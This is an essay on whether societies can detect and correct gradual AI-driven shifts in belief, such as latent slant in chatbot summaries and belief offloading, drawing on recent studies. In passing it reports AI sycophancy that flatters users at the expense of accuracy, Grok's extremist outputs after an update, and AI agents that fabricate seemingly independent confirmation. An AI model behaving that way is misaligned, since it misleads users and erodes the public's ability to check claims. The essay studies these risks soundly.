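# Can Societies Correct AI's Gradual Effects on Belief, or Do Those Effects Weaken Correction Itself?

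## What diffuse epistemic harm is, and what correcting it requires

Diffuse epistemic harm is a loss in the accuracy of people's beliefs or the quality of their reasoning that is small for each person but spread over very many people. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini could cause it on a large scale because hundreds of millions of people now take their questions to a handful of systems. People disagree about whether societies would notice and correct the harm. Some expect competition, audits and the press to expose flaws in AI systems much as they do in other products. Others argue that heavy use of these systems may make people and institutions less able to expose those flaws.

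Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work. The answer gets every date and number right, but it spends most of its length on the strikers' grievances and very little on the case against the strike. Several million other users get the same emphasis. Nobody at the company chose it, and a fact-checker would pass every sentence. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this from an experiment, in which accurate summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o left readers slightly more liberal in their opinions than Wikipedia's did.

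A lean of this kind is a latent slant, meaning a consistent lean in a model's answers that nobody asked for and that can be present even when every stated fact is true. It harms a reader because she takes a selection of facts for a fair sample and so misjudges what the full record supports. Growing more sympathetic to strikes does not in itself make her wrong about anything, and Wikipedia is a convenient point of comparison, not the truth. The same three paragraphs can improve her recall and leave her opinion less well founded. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, found that people who read AI summaries did better on factual tests than people who read Wikipedia articles or experts' blog posts.

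Propaganda has an author with a goal, so investigators can look for funding and memos, and exposure tends to discredit the whole campaign. A latent slant in an AI model may have no plan behind it to expose. Shu and colleagues note that bias can enter at several stages of a model's training, sometimes without anyone intending it, and can be hard to remove afterwards. They distinguish this from the bias that appears when a user instructs a model to argue for one side, since that user knows they asked for a one-sided argument.

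A slant is also harder to notice than a false answer. Someone eventually catches an invented court case or a wrong dose, because the case is missing from the law reports or the pharmacist objects. A slant shows up only across many answers, and each user sees only her own.

### How small shifts add up

Suppose opinion on a yes-or-no question follows a normal distribution, with half the population on each side of the midpoint. If an assistant moves everyone's opinion in the same direction by 0.02 standard deviations, about 0.8% of the population crosses the midpoint. The share on the favoured side rises from 50% to Φ(0.02), or about 50.8%, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

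Nobody would notice a shift this small in their own views. If men's heights changed by the same fraction of their spread, each man would grow by about a millimetre and a half. The people who change sides were already just short of the midpoint, and their views barely move either. Yet in an electorate of 100 million they number about 800,000, and because each of them leaves one side and joins the other, the gap between the sides changes by about 1.6 million. With a 90–10 split, the same shift moves opinion by only about 0.35 percentage points. An ordinary opinion poll would not detect either change.

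The figure of 0.02 is illustrative, but not unreasonably large. Shu and colleagues measured a shift of 0.14 standard deviations. If one adult in seven shifted by that much and everyone else not at all, the average shift would be 0.02, and the share crossing the midpoint would again be about 0.8 percentage points. However, participants gave their opinions immediately after reading, and an effect that fades within days would not accumulate. The study's press release, AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, suggested that modest effects could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment can't confirm it because each participant took part in only one session.

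The arithmetic also depends on people's beliefs shifting in the same direction. People have always picked up skewed ideas from neighbours, newspapers and teachers, but much of the skew cancels out across a population because the errors point in different directions. Less of it cancels out when people rely on only a few sources. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, observe that most users of language models rely on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so an update to one of these can push beliefs in a single direction across a whole society.

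The audiences are large enough. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and OpenAI announced later that year that its models reach more than one billion active users, CTV News reported. DoNews' Chinese news brief *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一* cites OpenAI's Adam Fry as putting ChatGPT at 1.2 billion weekly users on 2 November 2026, though the brief carries a notice that an AI model wrote it, so the figure calls for some caution. Google's Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users by August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). A monthly count includes anyone who opened the app once that month, so it isn't directly comparable with a weekly count, and the two can't be added because many people use both products. The available figures for Meta AI are less complete. TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social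 Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports that people use it most on WhatsApp, and that Meta's new Muse agent has 10 million users in the United States and Canada.

The number of people who use these products to find things out matters more here than the total number of users. OpenAI said earlier in 2026 that search within ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year, and the DoNews brief puts its search-type queries at about a fifth of Google's. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Google is merging its AI-written answers and ordinary search into one product. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still get an AI-written summary when she looks up the Seattle strike.

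### The correction chain

A society's means of correction are the people, institutions and methods it uses to find and repair its errors, such as surveys, science, journalism, courts and regulators. Undoing the effect of the slanted summaries takes four steps. Somebody must notice that opinion has changed, trace the change to the assistant, decide to act, and then repair both the assistant and the beliefs it shifted. These steps make up the correction chain, and correction capacity is how quickly and reliably a society can complete it.

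Noticing a gradual change in belief requires a baseline record of what people believed before AI assistants arrived, collected with questions that researchers can repeat word for word. Long-running surveys provide this for some attitudes, but there is much less data on how well people reason. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research (2026), describes measuring collective epistemic health as an open problem. It adds that a loss of skill may take years to show, and that the technology changes fast enough to undermine any study long enough to detect that loss.

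To trace the change, investigators need to compare people who used the assistant with similar people who didn't. An experiment creates the two groups by random draw. Outside an experiment, users differ from non-users in age, schooling and politics, and opinion about strikes also moves with the economy and with current strikes. Non-users are affected too, because they talk to users and read what users write. They may also read AI-written news, since Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote at least part of roughly 9% of newly published US news articles. As an assistant becomes more popular, fewer people remain for the comparison group.

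Correction also requires someone with a reason to act, which is less likely when the harm to each person is small. A patient injured by a drug can sue, but a reader whose view of strikes has moved by a fiftieth of a standard deviation has no specific loss to take to a lawyer, even if the total loss across the country is large. Someone else, such as a regulator, a newsroom or a developer that cares about its reputation, has to act on readers' behalf. They will also have to argue about what counts as a fault, because people who like the change in opinion may see nothing to fix. Marchal and colleagues concede that society has no single harmonious set of epistemic goals against which to judge a model.

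The last step is to correct both the model and the beliefs it shifted, and the second part is easy to forget. Suppose the developer retrains the model so that its account of the Seattle strike is balanced. People who read the old version will still believe what they did before the retraining. The balanced account doesn't reverse the earlier shift in their beliefs, and few of them will ask about the strike again.

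Guingrich and colleagues offer an account of why such beliefs might persist. In what they call belief offloading, a person relies on an AI system to form, keep or revise a belief, perhaps without realising it. She first adopts the belief because of how the system framed the matter, then strengthens it by reasoning from it or acting on it. It goes on guiding her in other settings long after the conversation, and by then it may have altered related beliefs. For example, a reader who came to think the 1919 strikers were justified may have judged a present-day dispute in that light and forgotten where the thought began. Correcting her about 1919 would not change her view of the present-day dispute. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often an ordinary chat has such lasting effects, and some of these shifts presumably fade on their own.

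For those that don't, the repairer needs a way to reach the people affected. A car maker that finds a faulty brake can write to the registered owners. An AI company would have to work out who read which summaries, and it is not obvious what it should tell them. Marchal and colleagues want public logs of significant model updates and retractions of outputs that are demonstrably false. Retractions would help with errors of fact, but not with a summary that is slanted even though every sentence in it is true.

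The four steps happen in sequence, so a moderate weakness at each one greatly lowers the chance of completing them all. If each step has a 90% chance of succeeding within some period, and we assume for simplicity that the chances are independent, all four succeed about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). At 80% per step the figure is 41%, and at 70% it is 24%. These percentages are invented, but because the chances multiply, it matters a great deal whether AI affects these steps.

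### Harms that spare the means of correction, and harms that damage them

The slanted summaries, as described so far, leave the means of correction intact. Historians can still read the Seattle newspapers of 1919, pollsters can still ask about strikes, and a research team can still assign readers at random and publish what it finds. Anyone who looks for the slant is as well equipped to find it as before, however many people it reaches. The damage then depends mainly on how strong the slant is and how long it lasts before somebody fixes it, plus any effect on people's beliefs that remains afterward.

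The summaries could instead be perfectly balanced, but so convenient that history students stop learning to compare sources, editors stop paying people to visit archives, and journal referees ask the same chatbot whether a paper is sound. Even if nobody held a false belief as a result, fewer people would be able to spot the next error, whatever its source, and it would probably last longer. The time to repair would then grow with use of the system rather than stay fixed.

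Marchal and colleagues list several harms of this second sort. In collective cognitive atrophy, people depend on AI systems to process information that they can no longer check themselves. In epistemic homogenization, reliance on similarly trained systems narrows the ways a society gathers and weighs evidence. They also fear a verification crisis, in which the usual tests of a claim, such as checking its source and looking for independent confirmation, stop working, partly because AI agents can fabricate what looks like independent confirmation. Marchal and colleagues present these harms as risks, not findings, and their forecasts concern systems more autonomous than today's chatbots.

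One harm can be of both sorts. A slant about whom to trust directly damages the means of correction. Guingrich and colleagues describe a person who adopts a belief from an AI system about which news sources are reliable, then forms many other beliefs by deferring to those sources. If the first belief is wrong, she has lost some of her ability to discover the error.

The dispute over AI's gradual effects on belief comes down to whether societies' ability to correct those effects will weaken as AI use grows. Two people could agree on exactly how biased today's assistants are and still disagree about the danger, because they expect different answers to that question.

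The hope that societies can correct AI's gradual effects on belief has a precedent in the philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he asked why sensible opinions prevail on the whole when ninety-nine people in a hundred are unable to judge any matter that is not self-evident. He answered that human errors "are corrigible", and that a person is "capable of rectifying his mistakes, by discussion and experience". Mill's low estimate of most people's judgment supports this hope more than it weakens it. If he was right, correction has never required most people to notice a mistake, as long as a few could and the others had a way to hear them.

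But Mill wrote that we may rely on human judgement "only when the means of setting it right are kept constantly at hand". He thought that facts and arguments have no effect until somebody brings them before the mind, and that few facts make their meaning plain without commentary. He was writing against censorship, and his remedy was to let every side speak, but a latent slant in an AI assistant doesn't stop any side from speaking. The case against the Seattle strike is still available in print, in the library and on Wikipedia, but a reader whose assistant gave it half a sentence may never see it. The assistant now also supplies the commentary that Mill thought facts required. Mill assumed, too, that a person corrects his opinions by hearing people "of every variety of opinion", whereas someone who asks one assistant gets a single composed answer.

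## The case that ordinary pressures will correct AI's effects on belief

Most people who ask an assistant about the Seattle strike will never compare its answer with anything in a library. On the optimistic view they don't have to, because a few people will make the comparison and the developer will respond to what they find. The argument has four premises:

1. A flaw in a widely used model leaves traces that outsiders can find.
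2. Rivals, users, auditors and reporters have reasons to look for those traces.
3. The developer can change the model for everyone within days.
4. Any harm before the fix is small, and people recover from it.

If all of this is true, the harm AI does to beliefs, spread across many people, stays limited however many of them use it. People with a reason to look would notice the flaw, trace it to the model and press the developer to act, and the developer would fix the model with a central update. Nobody would need to track down the readers of the old answers, because their beliefs would have moved only slightly and would drift back.

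How far a slanted model shifts opinion depends a lot on how quickly the developer fixes it. Suppose, for illustration, that the slant moves average opinion by 0.02 standard deviations a year on an evenly split question, and that none of the shift fades. About 0.07% of the population will have crossed the midpoint if the developer fixes the model after a month, and about 4% if the fix takes five years.

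### Finding a flaw and fixing it centrally

Bias is easier to check in an AI model than in a teacher, whose lessons leave no transcript, because anyone can ask a model the same question hundreds of times and compare the answers. A researcher can request 500 accounts of the Seattle strike, for example, and count the sentences on each side. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* describes a small test of this kind, in which the journalist Kelsey Piper put the same 15 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek. She found that all three tended to express liberal, secular values, even in languages whose typical speakers don't share them. Piper needed nobody's permission to run the test, although 15 questions are too few to measure a slant precisely.

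Once a developer accepts that there is a fault, one update reaches every user, whereas a corrected textbook reaches only the schools that buy the new edition. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But a central update can also spread a fault just as quickly. According to The Argument, Elon Musk's company xAI updated Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, in 2025 so that it would not shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself MechaHitler, and xAI quickly reversed many of the changes. Anyone could recognise this failure from a single reply, which isn't true of a latent slant.

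Some harms don't come from a fault in the model. *Sociopolitical Risks of AI* gives the example of a million coherent, policy-compliant submissions that together overwhelm a public agency. No single submission is defective, so the developer has no bad output to train the model to avoid.

### How the five correctives should work

In theory, competition works through paying customers. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) observes that a law firm won't pay for a model that garbles case law, however entertaining the errors, and that banks and consultancies have similar needs. A social media company can profit from flat-earth videos if they hold people's attention. An AI developer could try to sell accuracy to businesses and comforting answers to everyone else, but Vox doubts that this would work well, because it is hard to add political bias to a model without making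 it less useful. The philosopher Dan Williams adds that dangerous or false answers carry legal and reputational risks for developers, in a passage quoted by Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*

In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel expect advertising to change these incentives. OpenAI began showing adverts to ChatGPT's free users in early 2026, and annualised revenue from them passed $100 million within six weeks. The company says adverts don't influence the answers. Brady and Finkel reply that the product can change even if advertisers never influence an answer, because a company that sells attention will gradually favour whatever keeps people chatting, and people may well prefer flattery. Their evidence comes mainly from the history of social media, not from any measured change in ChatGPT since the adverts appeared.

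Even without adverts, business customers' demand for accuracy may not improve the answers that matter here. A lawyer will check that a case exists because a judge might ask about it. She has no such reason to check an account of the 1919 strikes, and a model's legal citations can improve without its accounts of strikes becoming more balanced.

Switching gives ordinary users some of the same power. Someone who distrusts one assistant can open another in seconds, often for free. Even if only a few per cent of customers leave after a scandal, the developer has a reason to fix the fault, which also benefits those who stay. But the threat of leaving works only if the alternatives differ. The Argument notes that the leading developers use overlapping training data and hire from the same pool of a few thousand researchers, so a user who leaves one assistant because of a slant may find the same slant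 in the next. AI summaries in search engines also make casual comparison less likely. In a Pew Research Center study from March 2025 that The Argument cites, people were half as likely to click on a link when an AI summary appeared.

Developers and outsiders can audit a model, meaning test its behaviour in a structured way, without waiting for a user to become suspicious. An auditor might ask a model for the strongest case for a strike and the strongest case against it, repeat this for hundreds of disputes, and have readers score the pairs without knowing which model wrote them. If she reuses the questions, she can also compare this year's model with last year's.

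Vox reports on a study of more than 1.6 million requests in which X users asked Grok or Perplexity, an AI search engine, to check a claim. The two chatbots agreed in most cases and diverged strongly in only a small fraction, though agreement between them can't expose a mistake that both make. Grok also agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. However, the comparison with fact-checkers tested Grok as programmers reach it through the developer interface, not as it replies to people on X. Auditors can therefore end up testing a version of a product that most of its audience never uses.

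Developers can also learn from telemetry, the data they collect on how people use a deployed model and how it behaves. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, cites an internal OpenAI study which found that about half of ChatGPT use consists of asking something, rather than producing writing or completing a task. With such data, a company can see which subjects people ask about. It can also give an update to a small share of users first and check whether complaints rise. Outsiders have no comparable data. But chat records don't normally include what the user believed before and after, so a reader who thanks the assistant for a lopsided account of the strike looks the same in them as one who was satisfied with a fair account.

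Journalism adds publicity: a developer may leave an awkward test result unaddressed for months, but it has to respond faster once customers and regulators have read about it in a newspaper. Reporters can also detect subtler changes than the MechaHitler episode. The Argument mentions a *New York Times* analysis that found Grok had moved right on government and the economy while its answers on social questions still leaned left.

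Optimists can admit that each of these correctives is unreliable, because only one has to find the flaw. Adding correctives therefore makes correction more likely, unlike adding steps to a chain in which every step must work. If each of the five has an independent 30% chance of catching a given flaw within a year, at least one will catch it about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵).

The five correctives are probably not independent, though. Reporters draw on auditors' results, users switch after reading the reporting, and rivals with similar training data may have the same flaw. In the worst case, all five succeed or fail together, and the chance of detection falls back to 30%. The correctives are closer to independent when an error is obvious, because many people can notice it separately. A slant is more likely to escape all five, since each depends on somebody suspecting that accurate answers might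 still be lopsided.

### The evidence that mass persuasion is hard

Research on political persuasion supports the premise that AI's effects on belief do little harm before they are corrected. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the effects of generative AI on the 2024 elections. Nearly half the world's population could vote during the 2023–2024 cycle, and some commentators had predicted disaster. Simon and Altay concluded that the large effects didn't happen and that older influences, including politicians' willingness to lie and break norms, mattered much more.

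Simon and Altay's main explanation is that voters are hard to move by any method because they already have party loyalties, social identities and interests. They cite Kalla and Broockman's 2017 analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In a later experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political adverts over eight months, and the adverts had only small effects on turnout. Another team removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on their political knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

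Generative AI makes messages cheaper to produce, but it doesn't give voters more time to read them. A shortage of fakes never limited misinformation either. Simon and Altay argue that the people who consume most of it go looking for it, and that a real photograph with a false caption is enough for them. The source also matters more than the production quality. A poor-quality phone video from the BBC will have more impact than a sharp one from a stranger, and AI can improve the stranger's video without giving him the BBC's reputation. News outlets have strong reasons not to mislead people with AI, because exposure by a competitor could destroy them.

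Simon and Altay accept that a conversation with a chatbot can change people's minds. But people were paid to take part in the experiments that showed this, whereas a real campaign would first have to persuade voters to talk to its chatbot.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a political science preprint that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in May, makes a similar forecast for a world where AI use is widespread. It predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, that most people will still follow little political news, and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. It expects larger effects from actors with few resources, who can use AI to monitor people and produce content more easily, and from governments that control AI's development, which may embed their preferred narratives in the models. The point about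 governments makes the general forecast harder to apply to latent slant. If a slant that a government plants in a model can influence people, an accidental one presumably can too, although a government has the added advantage of being able to suppress competing accounts.

The election studies are weak evidence about the effects of the Seattle summaries. They mostly measure how campaign messages affect people who didn't ask for them, many of whom already have firm loyalties. Someone who asks an assistant about 1919 is already paying attention, probably has no party line on the subject, and has no opposing campaign warning her about the answer. Because the source matters to her, she is less likely to believe the stranger's video but more likely to believe an assistant she trusts.

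Simon and Altay attribute successful persuasion to trust in the source. People quickly accepted that Queen Elizabeth II had died, and they accept counterintuitive facts about how continents formed, because they trust journalists and scientists on such matters. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which only 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news and information, and only 7% used it for that. Simon and Altay expect chatbots to gain more of the trust that experts enjoy as use grows and accuracy improves.

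Still, part of their evidence applies here. They report that people usually change their views only a little in response to new information, and that the change seldom lasts. This gives some reason to expect a small shift in views about strikes to fade.

### The claim that chatbots improve public belief

Some writers go further and expect AI assistants to leave the public better informed than it was in the age of social media. Matthews distinguishes diverging technologies, which expose a population to more varied accounts of reality, from converging ones, which bring people's accounts closer together. He cites the printing press and social media as diverging technologies and American network television as a converging one. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinnertime were tuned to one of three newscasts.

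Matthews thinks chatbots are more like network television than social media because developers train them on similar bodies of text, and because a chatbot behaves in much the same way for everyone until a user gives it context, whereas a social media feed is different for each person from the start. One of his examples is Grok's response to the death of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot in Minneapolis. Vox recounts that Musk, whose company built Grok, had claimed that she tried to run people over, and that Grok contradicted him when X users asked it about the video.

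Williams developed the idea in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, an essay that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) dates to 3 March 2026. He argues that chatbots are "technocratising", meaning that they move influence back towards experts. He thinks this happens partly because developers compete to sell expert-level answers, and partly because chatbots are well suited to explaining what experts think. According to *Anti-Social Media*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Williams stresses that chatbots can answer very particular questions and any number of follow-ups, and that they avoid the condescension that puts people off human experts. Vox adds that a person can concede a point in a private chat without losing face. Experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories give this some support.

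Williams expects only an effect "at the margin". He thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to voters' preferences would probably do more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in how people get information. He later told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, that there was enormous uncertainty about AI's effects at almost every level.

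John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, tried to put numbers on the idea in an article of 28 March 2026. He used the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political views. In a critique for UnHerd (2026), the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch describes the method. Burn-Murdoch used language models to play the part of users and told half of them what to believe, based on survey data. These simulated users then discussed political subjects with the main chatbots. To estimate a user's opinion after a chat, he took a weighted average of the user's starting opinion *u* and the chatbot's response *c*:

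new opinion = 0.8*u* + 0.2*c*

Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left* reports that Grok pulled users towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. All of these chatbots appeared to draw people away from the extremes.

Much of this convergence comes from the formula. If a chatbot always answers −2 on a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), a user at +9 moves to +6.8 and a user at −9 moves to −7.6, so the gap between them shrinks by a fifth, from 18 points to 14.4. It would shrink by the same amount if the chatbot always answered −9, or if everything it said were false. The exercise can show where the chatbots' answers lie and how far they change to suit the user, and it did find that chatbots from several companies gave fairly moderate answers. But the size of their influence on people is an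 assumption.

Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% weight has no proper basis. Burn-Murdoch took it from a study in *Science* of how far chatbots can shift people's opinions, but the chatbots in that study were told to persuade. An ordinary answer might have much less effect, and a simulated user may not respond as a person would. Rosen-Birch also thinks the analysis neglects sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. If a chatbot only repeated each user's view, *c* would equal *u* and nobody's views would converge. Matthews says sycophancy is his biggest reason to doubt his own theory. He suspects serious cases affect a minority of users after very long conversations, and that the threat of large payouts is pushing companies to reduce the problem, but he isn't sure of either.

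If the results are roughly right, they are also less reassuring about latent slant than the word "moderate" suggests. Hvylya notes that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pull most people slightly to the left. Because all three pull in the same direction, their effects wouldn't cancel out for a user who switched among them. Whether the drift makes people's beliefs more accurate depends on the subject. Moving towards the experts on vaccine safety usually means moving towards the evidence, but there is no particular reason to think the centre of opinion on how much to tax the rich is correct.

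Converging on a single source improves people's beliefs only while the source is accurate. According to Hvylya's *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus*, Williams accepts that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that chatbots might reduce the variety of views in a society. Network television had the same weakness. Matthews recalls that the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South. Vox warns that chatbots could make experts' honest mistakes harder to detect and are already taking revenue from the news organisations whose reporting they summarise.

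Disagreement often makes people check a claim. Matthews describes two people who see different things in a phone video and ask Grok to settle it. If Grok's answer is right, one of them drops a mistake, but if they both accept a wrong answer, they share the mistake and have little reason to watch the video again.

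## The case that AI can weaken the means of correction

The two people who accept Grok's wrong answer about a phone video can still learn the truth from a third person who watches it carefully. Pessimists about correction think AI will make such people harder to find. They argue that AI shifts many people's beliefs gradually and in the same direction, so few notice a contrast that would make them suspicious. Historians, pollsters and reporters might still detect the shift, but they now use the same systems as everyone else. Each time relying on those systems weakens their judgement, they become less able to notice the next loss. The pessimists conclude that societies become less able to correct these effects as AI use grows, and that this decline is easy to miss.

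Weaker correction leaves more mistakes uncorrected even if AI adds none of its own. Suppose a society makes 100 new mistakes each year and corrects half of those outstanding. The number of uncorrected mistakes settles at 200, where the 100 corrected each year equal the 100 new ones. If the society corrects only a quarter each year, the number settles at 400.

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a Toronto-led working draft from March 2026, that a slant in an assistant's conversations is harder to contest than one in a newspaper because the conversations are private. A newspaper's competitors can publicly attack a tendentious article, but critics of an assistant have no common place to do so. Researchers can partly get round this by questioning the model themselves, as Piper did, but they can't easily reproduce what an assistant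 with months of memory tells one user.

Mill observed that a few careful people are enough to correct an error. If one historian in a hundred still reads the Seattle newspapers of 1919, she can find the slant and publish it. To make their case, the pessimists therefore have to show either that people like her will disappear or that nobody will listen to them.

### Why losses of judgement might compound

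The fullest account of how such losses could compound is *The good, the bad and the ugly*, a 2026 essay by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The essay argues that "epistemics", meaning how people make sense of the world and work out what is true, reinforce themselves whether they are good or bad. People with accurate information and sound methods can recognise which new tools would improve their thinking, while people with poor information choose worse tools and so tend to stay badly informed.

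Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as examples of self-reinforcing improvement. Its examples of self-reinforcing decline are cults that make members cut off doubting relatives, and Scientology, which treats psychiatrists' rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. The examples of decline are weaker support for a claim about whole societies. A cult has to isolate its members because they would otherwise keep meeting people who disagree, and most ChatGPT users still have relatives who argue with them.

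AI adds feedback of its own. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so an inaccuracy in one generation can reappear in the next. Early assistants also shape what people expect, which affects what developers can sell later. People could come to trust an early fact-checking tool and keep trusting it after better tools arrive, particularly in subjects where they can't tell whether a tool is accurate.

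Forethought thinks AI could equally make facts much easier to check, and it doesn't predict that things will go badly. It thinks the early direction matters because two historical limits on self-reinforcement may weaken.

Distorting a society's beliefs has taken a lot of human effort, which is one limit on how far the distortion can go. A propagandist needs willing accomplices, and the more he distorts, the more opposition he provokes and the fewer people will help him. Improvements in public reasoning are also limited, because people have little incentive to guard against threats to it while it is working well. If AI supplies the labour, it becomes easier to keep distorting public reasoning or to keep improving it. The need for accomplices mainly limits deliberate propaganda, though, because a latent slant can spread without them.

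Adaptation is the other brake on changes in public reasoning. When public reasoning improves, liars become subtler, and when it gets worse, people lose trust and invent new ways to establish what is true. Forethought worries that people and institutions adapt at human speed while AI changes their surroundings much faster. Some of the work of correction also gets faster, since an auditor can put hundreds of questions to a model overnight. But tracking opinion over five years still takes five years, and legislators still have to agree on a law to act on the results.

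Forethought concedes that self-correction exists and that the spirals won't continue forever. It also accepts that people aren't infinitely suggestible and can compare what they hear with direct evidence or with what people in other countries and communities say. But AI may make both comparisons harder, for instance if people see the world mainly through their assistants, so this protection could weaken without disappearing. Direct evidence also does little to correct a latent slant, because such a slant seldom has consequences a reader would notice.

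Forethought adds in a footnote that slow adaptation may raise the chance of extreme decline more than the chance of extreme improvement. It expects some protective tools to work even as people adapt to them. For example, a record of where a claim or picture came from is hard to fake, and software that highlights loaded language would help even if politicians learned to be subtler. Forethought says it hasn't explored this question deeply.

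A loss can reinforce itself without growing forever. If each unit of lost judgement causes another half unit, the total loss is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which approaches 2. If each unit causes at least one more, the loss keeps growing until something else stops it. Forethought doesn't estimate how much further loss each unit causes, so its argument gives better reason to worry about compounding than to predict collapse.

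Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, a paper with 30 authors, identify three mechanisms by which AI could cause a general decline:

- **Persuasion and manipulation.** People can use AI to manipulate others for money or political gain, and a sycophantic model can mislead its user when nobody intended it.
- **Cognitive offloading.** People hand mental work to AI in ways that earlier technologies didn't allow, and their own abilities may decline.
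- **Feedback loops.** People and AI systems learn from each other's output, as AI systems do from one another's, which narrows the range of ideas that all of them draw on.

Yang and colleagues think these mechanisms probably amplify one another. In the Seattle case, for example, a student who no longer reads the old newspapers is less able to resist the summary's slant. She absorbs it and repeats it in a web article under her own name. A later model trains on the article, and the next student meets the same view both in her assistant's answer and in a source that looks independent. Because she sees less disagreement, she has even less reason to open the newspapers.

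The same kind of loop could form in news. Marchal and colleagues describe AI systems that report events and others that take in those reports and spread them further. Neither this scenario nor the student's shows how often such loops occur or how strong they are.

Yang and colleagues describe a risk without predicting that it will happen. They say feedback is already making ideas more uniform but only "potentially" leads to fragmentation. They also think AI could greatly improve how people reason, though not by default. Yang's coauthors include Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who ran well-known experiments in which a chatbot talked people out of conspiracy theories. They evidently aren't persuaded by those results that AI will correct beliefs on balance.

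### How correction could fail inside institutions

People who notice an error usually need an institution to act on it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues model governance as a loop of input, processing and feedback. In the input stage, citizens send information and demands to institutions, for example by voting, suing or commenting on a proposed rule. Officials, judges and legislators then process this input and decide. In the feedback stage, they announce and explain the decision so that people can contest it, and the objections become new input. A government corrects its mistakes only if the input affects the decision and citizens can understand the explanation.

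The draft describes seven failure modes, which damage different parts of this loop.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Where it damages the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people rely on similar models, so public debate contains fewer ways of framing a problem | Public beliefs, and so input |
| Belief reinforcement | A personalised assistant keeps agreeing with its user, and her views harden | Public beliefs, and so input |
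| Congested bureaucracy | Cheap AI-written submissions exceed what officials can read | Processing |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible content arrives faster than anyone can check it | Processing |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reliably reconstruct why an AI system reached a decision | Accountability, and so feedback |
| Normative centralisation | A government buys a model and gets the developer's values with it | Authority over decisions |
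| Power concentration | Institutions need citizens less and AI companies more | The link between processing and feedback, and other stages |

Public comments show how AI can make public feedback less reliable even when everyone is honest. Writing a comment on a proposed rule used to take effort, which kept the number of comments within what officials could read. It also meant that a long, well-argued letter was a rough sign that its writer cared about the subject and knew something about it. Suppose an agency verifies every commenter's identity, but most commenters now use AI to draft their letters. The length and polish of a letter then no longer indicate how much its writer knows or cares, so officials can misread public opinion.

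An agency could use AI to sort the comments, but sorting errors would then affect whose views officials see. A strict filter would reject comments from real citizens, while a loose one would let the flood through. If the agency demands more complicated forms instead, people with time and lawyers will cope best. However, people produced the flood in the draft's only example of an overwhelmed agency. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many public-records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff away from running elections. The case shows that a flood of requests can disrupt an office's work, but it isn't evidence that AI has caused one.

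The flood of plausible content could make people less likely to listen to the historian who finds the slant. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that people may be able to recover the truth in principle but fail to make it common knowledge in time to act on it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds the possibility of "epistemic learned helplessness", in which people find it so hard to tell true from false that they stop trying. Someone in that state would ignore even an accurate correction.

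Opaque decisions make it harder to trace a fault to its cause. A court can question an official about her reasons, but an AI system's stated reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer. An AI system can also make millions of decisions, far more than appeals courts could review, and trade secrecy may prevent investigators from examining the model. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) warns that officials will have new opportunities to deflect blame once governments use AI. It also argues that AI could strengthen democracy, for instance by improving public services and letting more citizens take part in policymaking.

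In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026), the Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey make a bolder argument about how AI affects the people inside institutions. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as journalism or medicine, not an organisation such as a newspaper or hospital. Journalism, for example, is committed to telling the truth, and a newspaper that won't publish corrections loses legitimacy. Software could check a newspaper's facts without giving anyone there a reason to admit a mistake.

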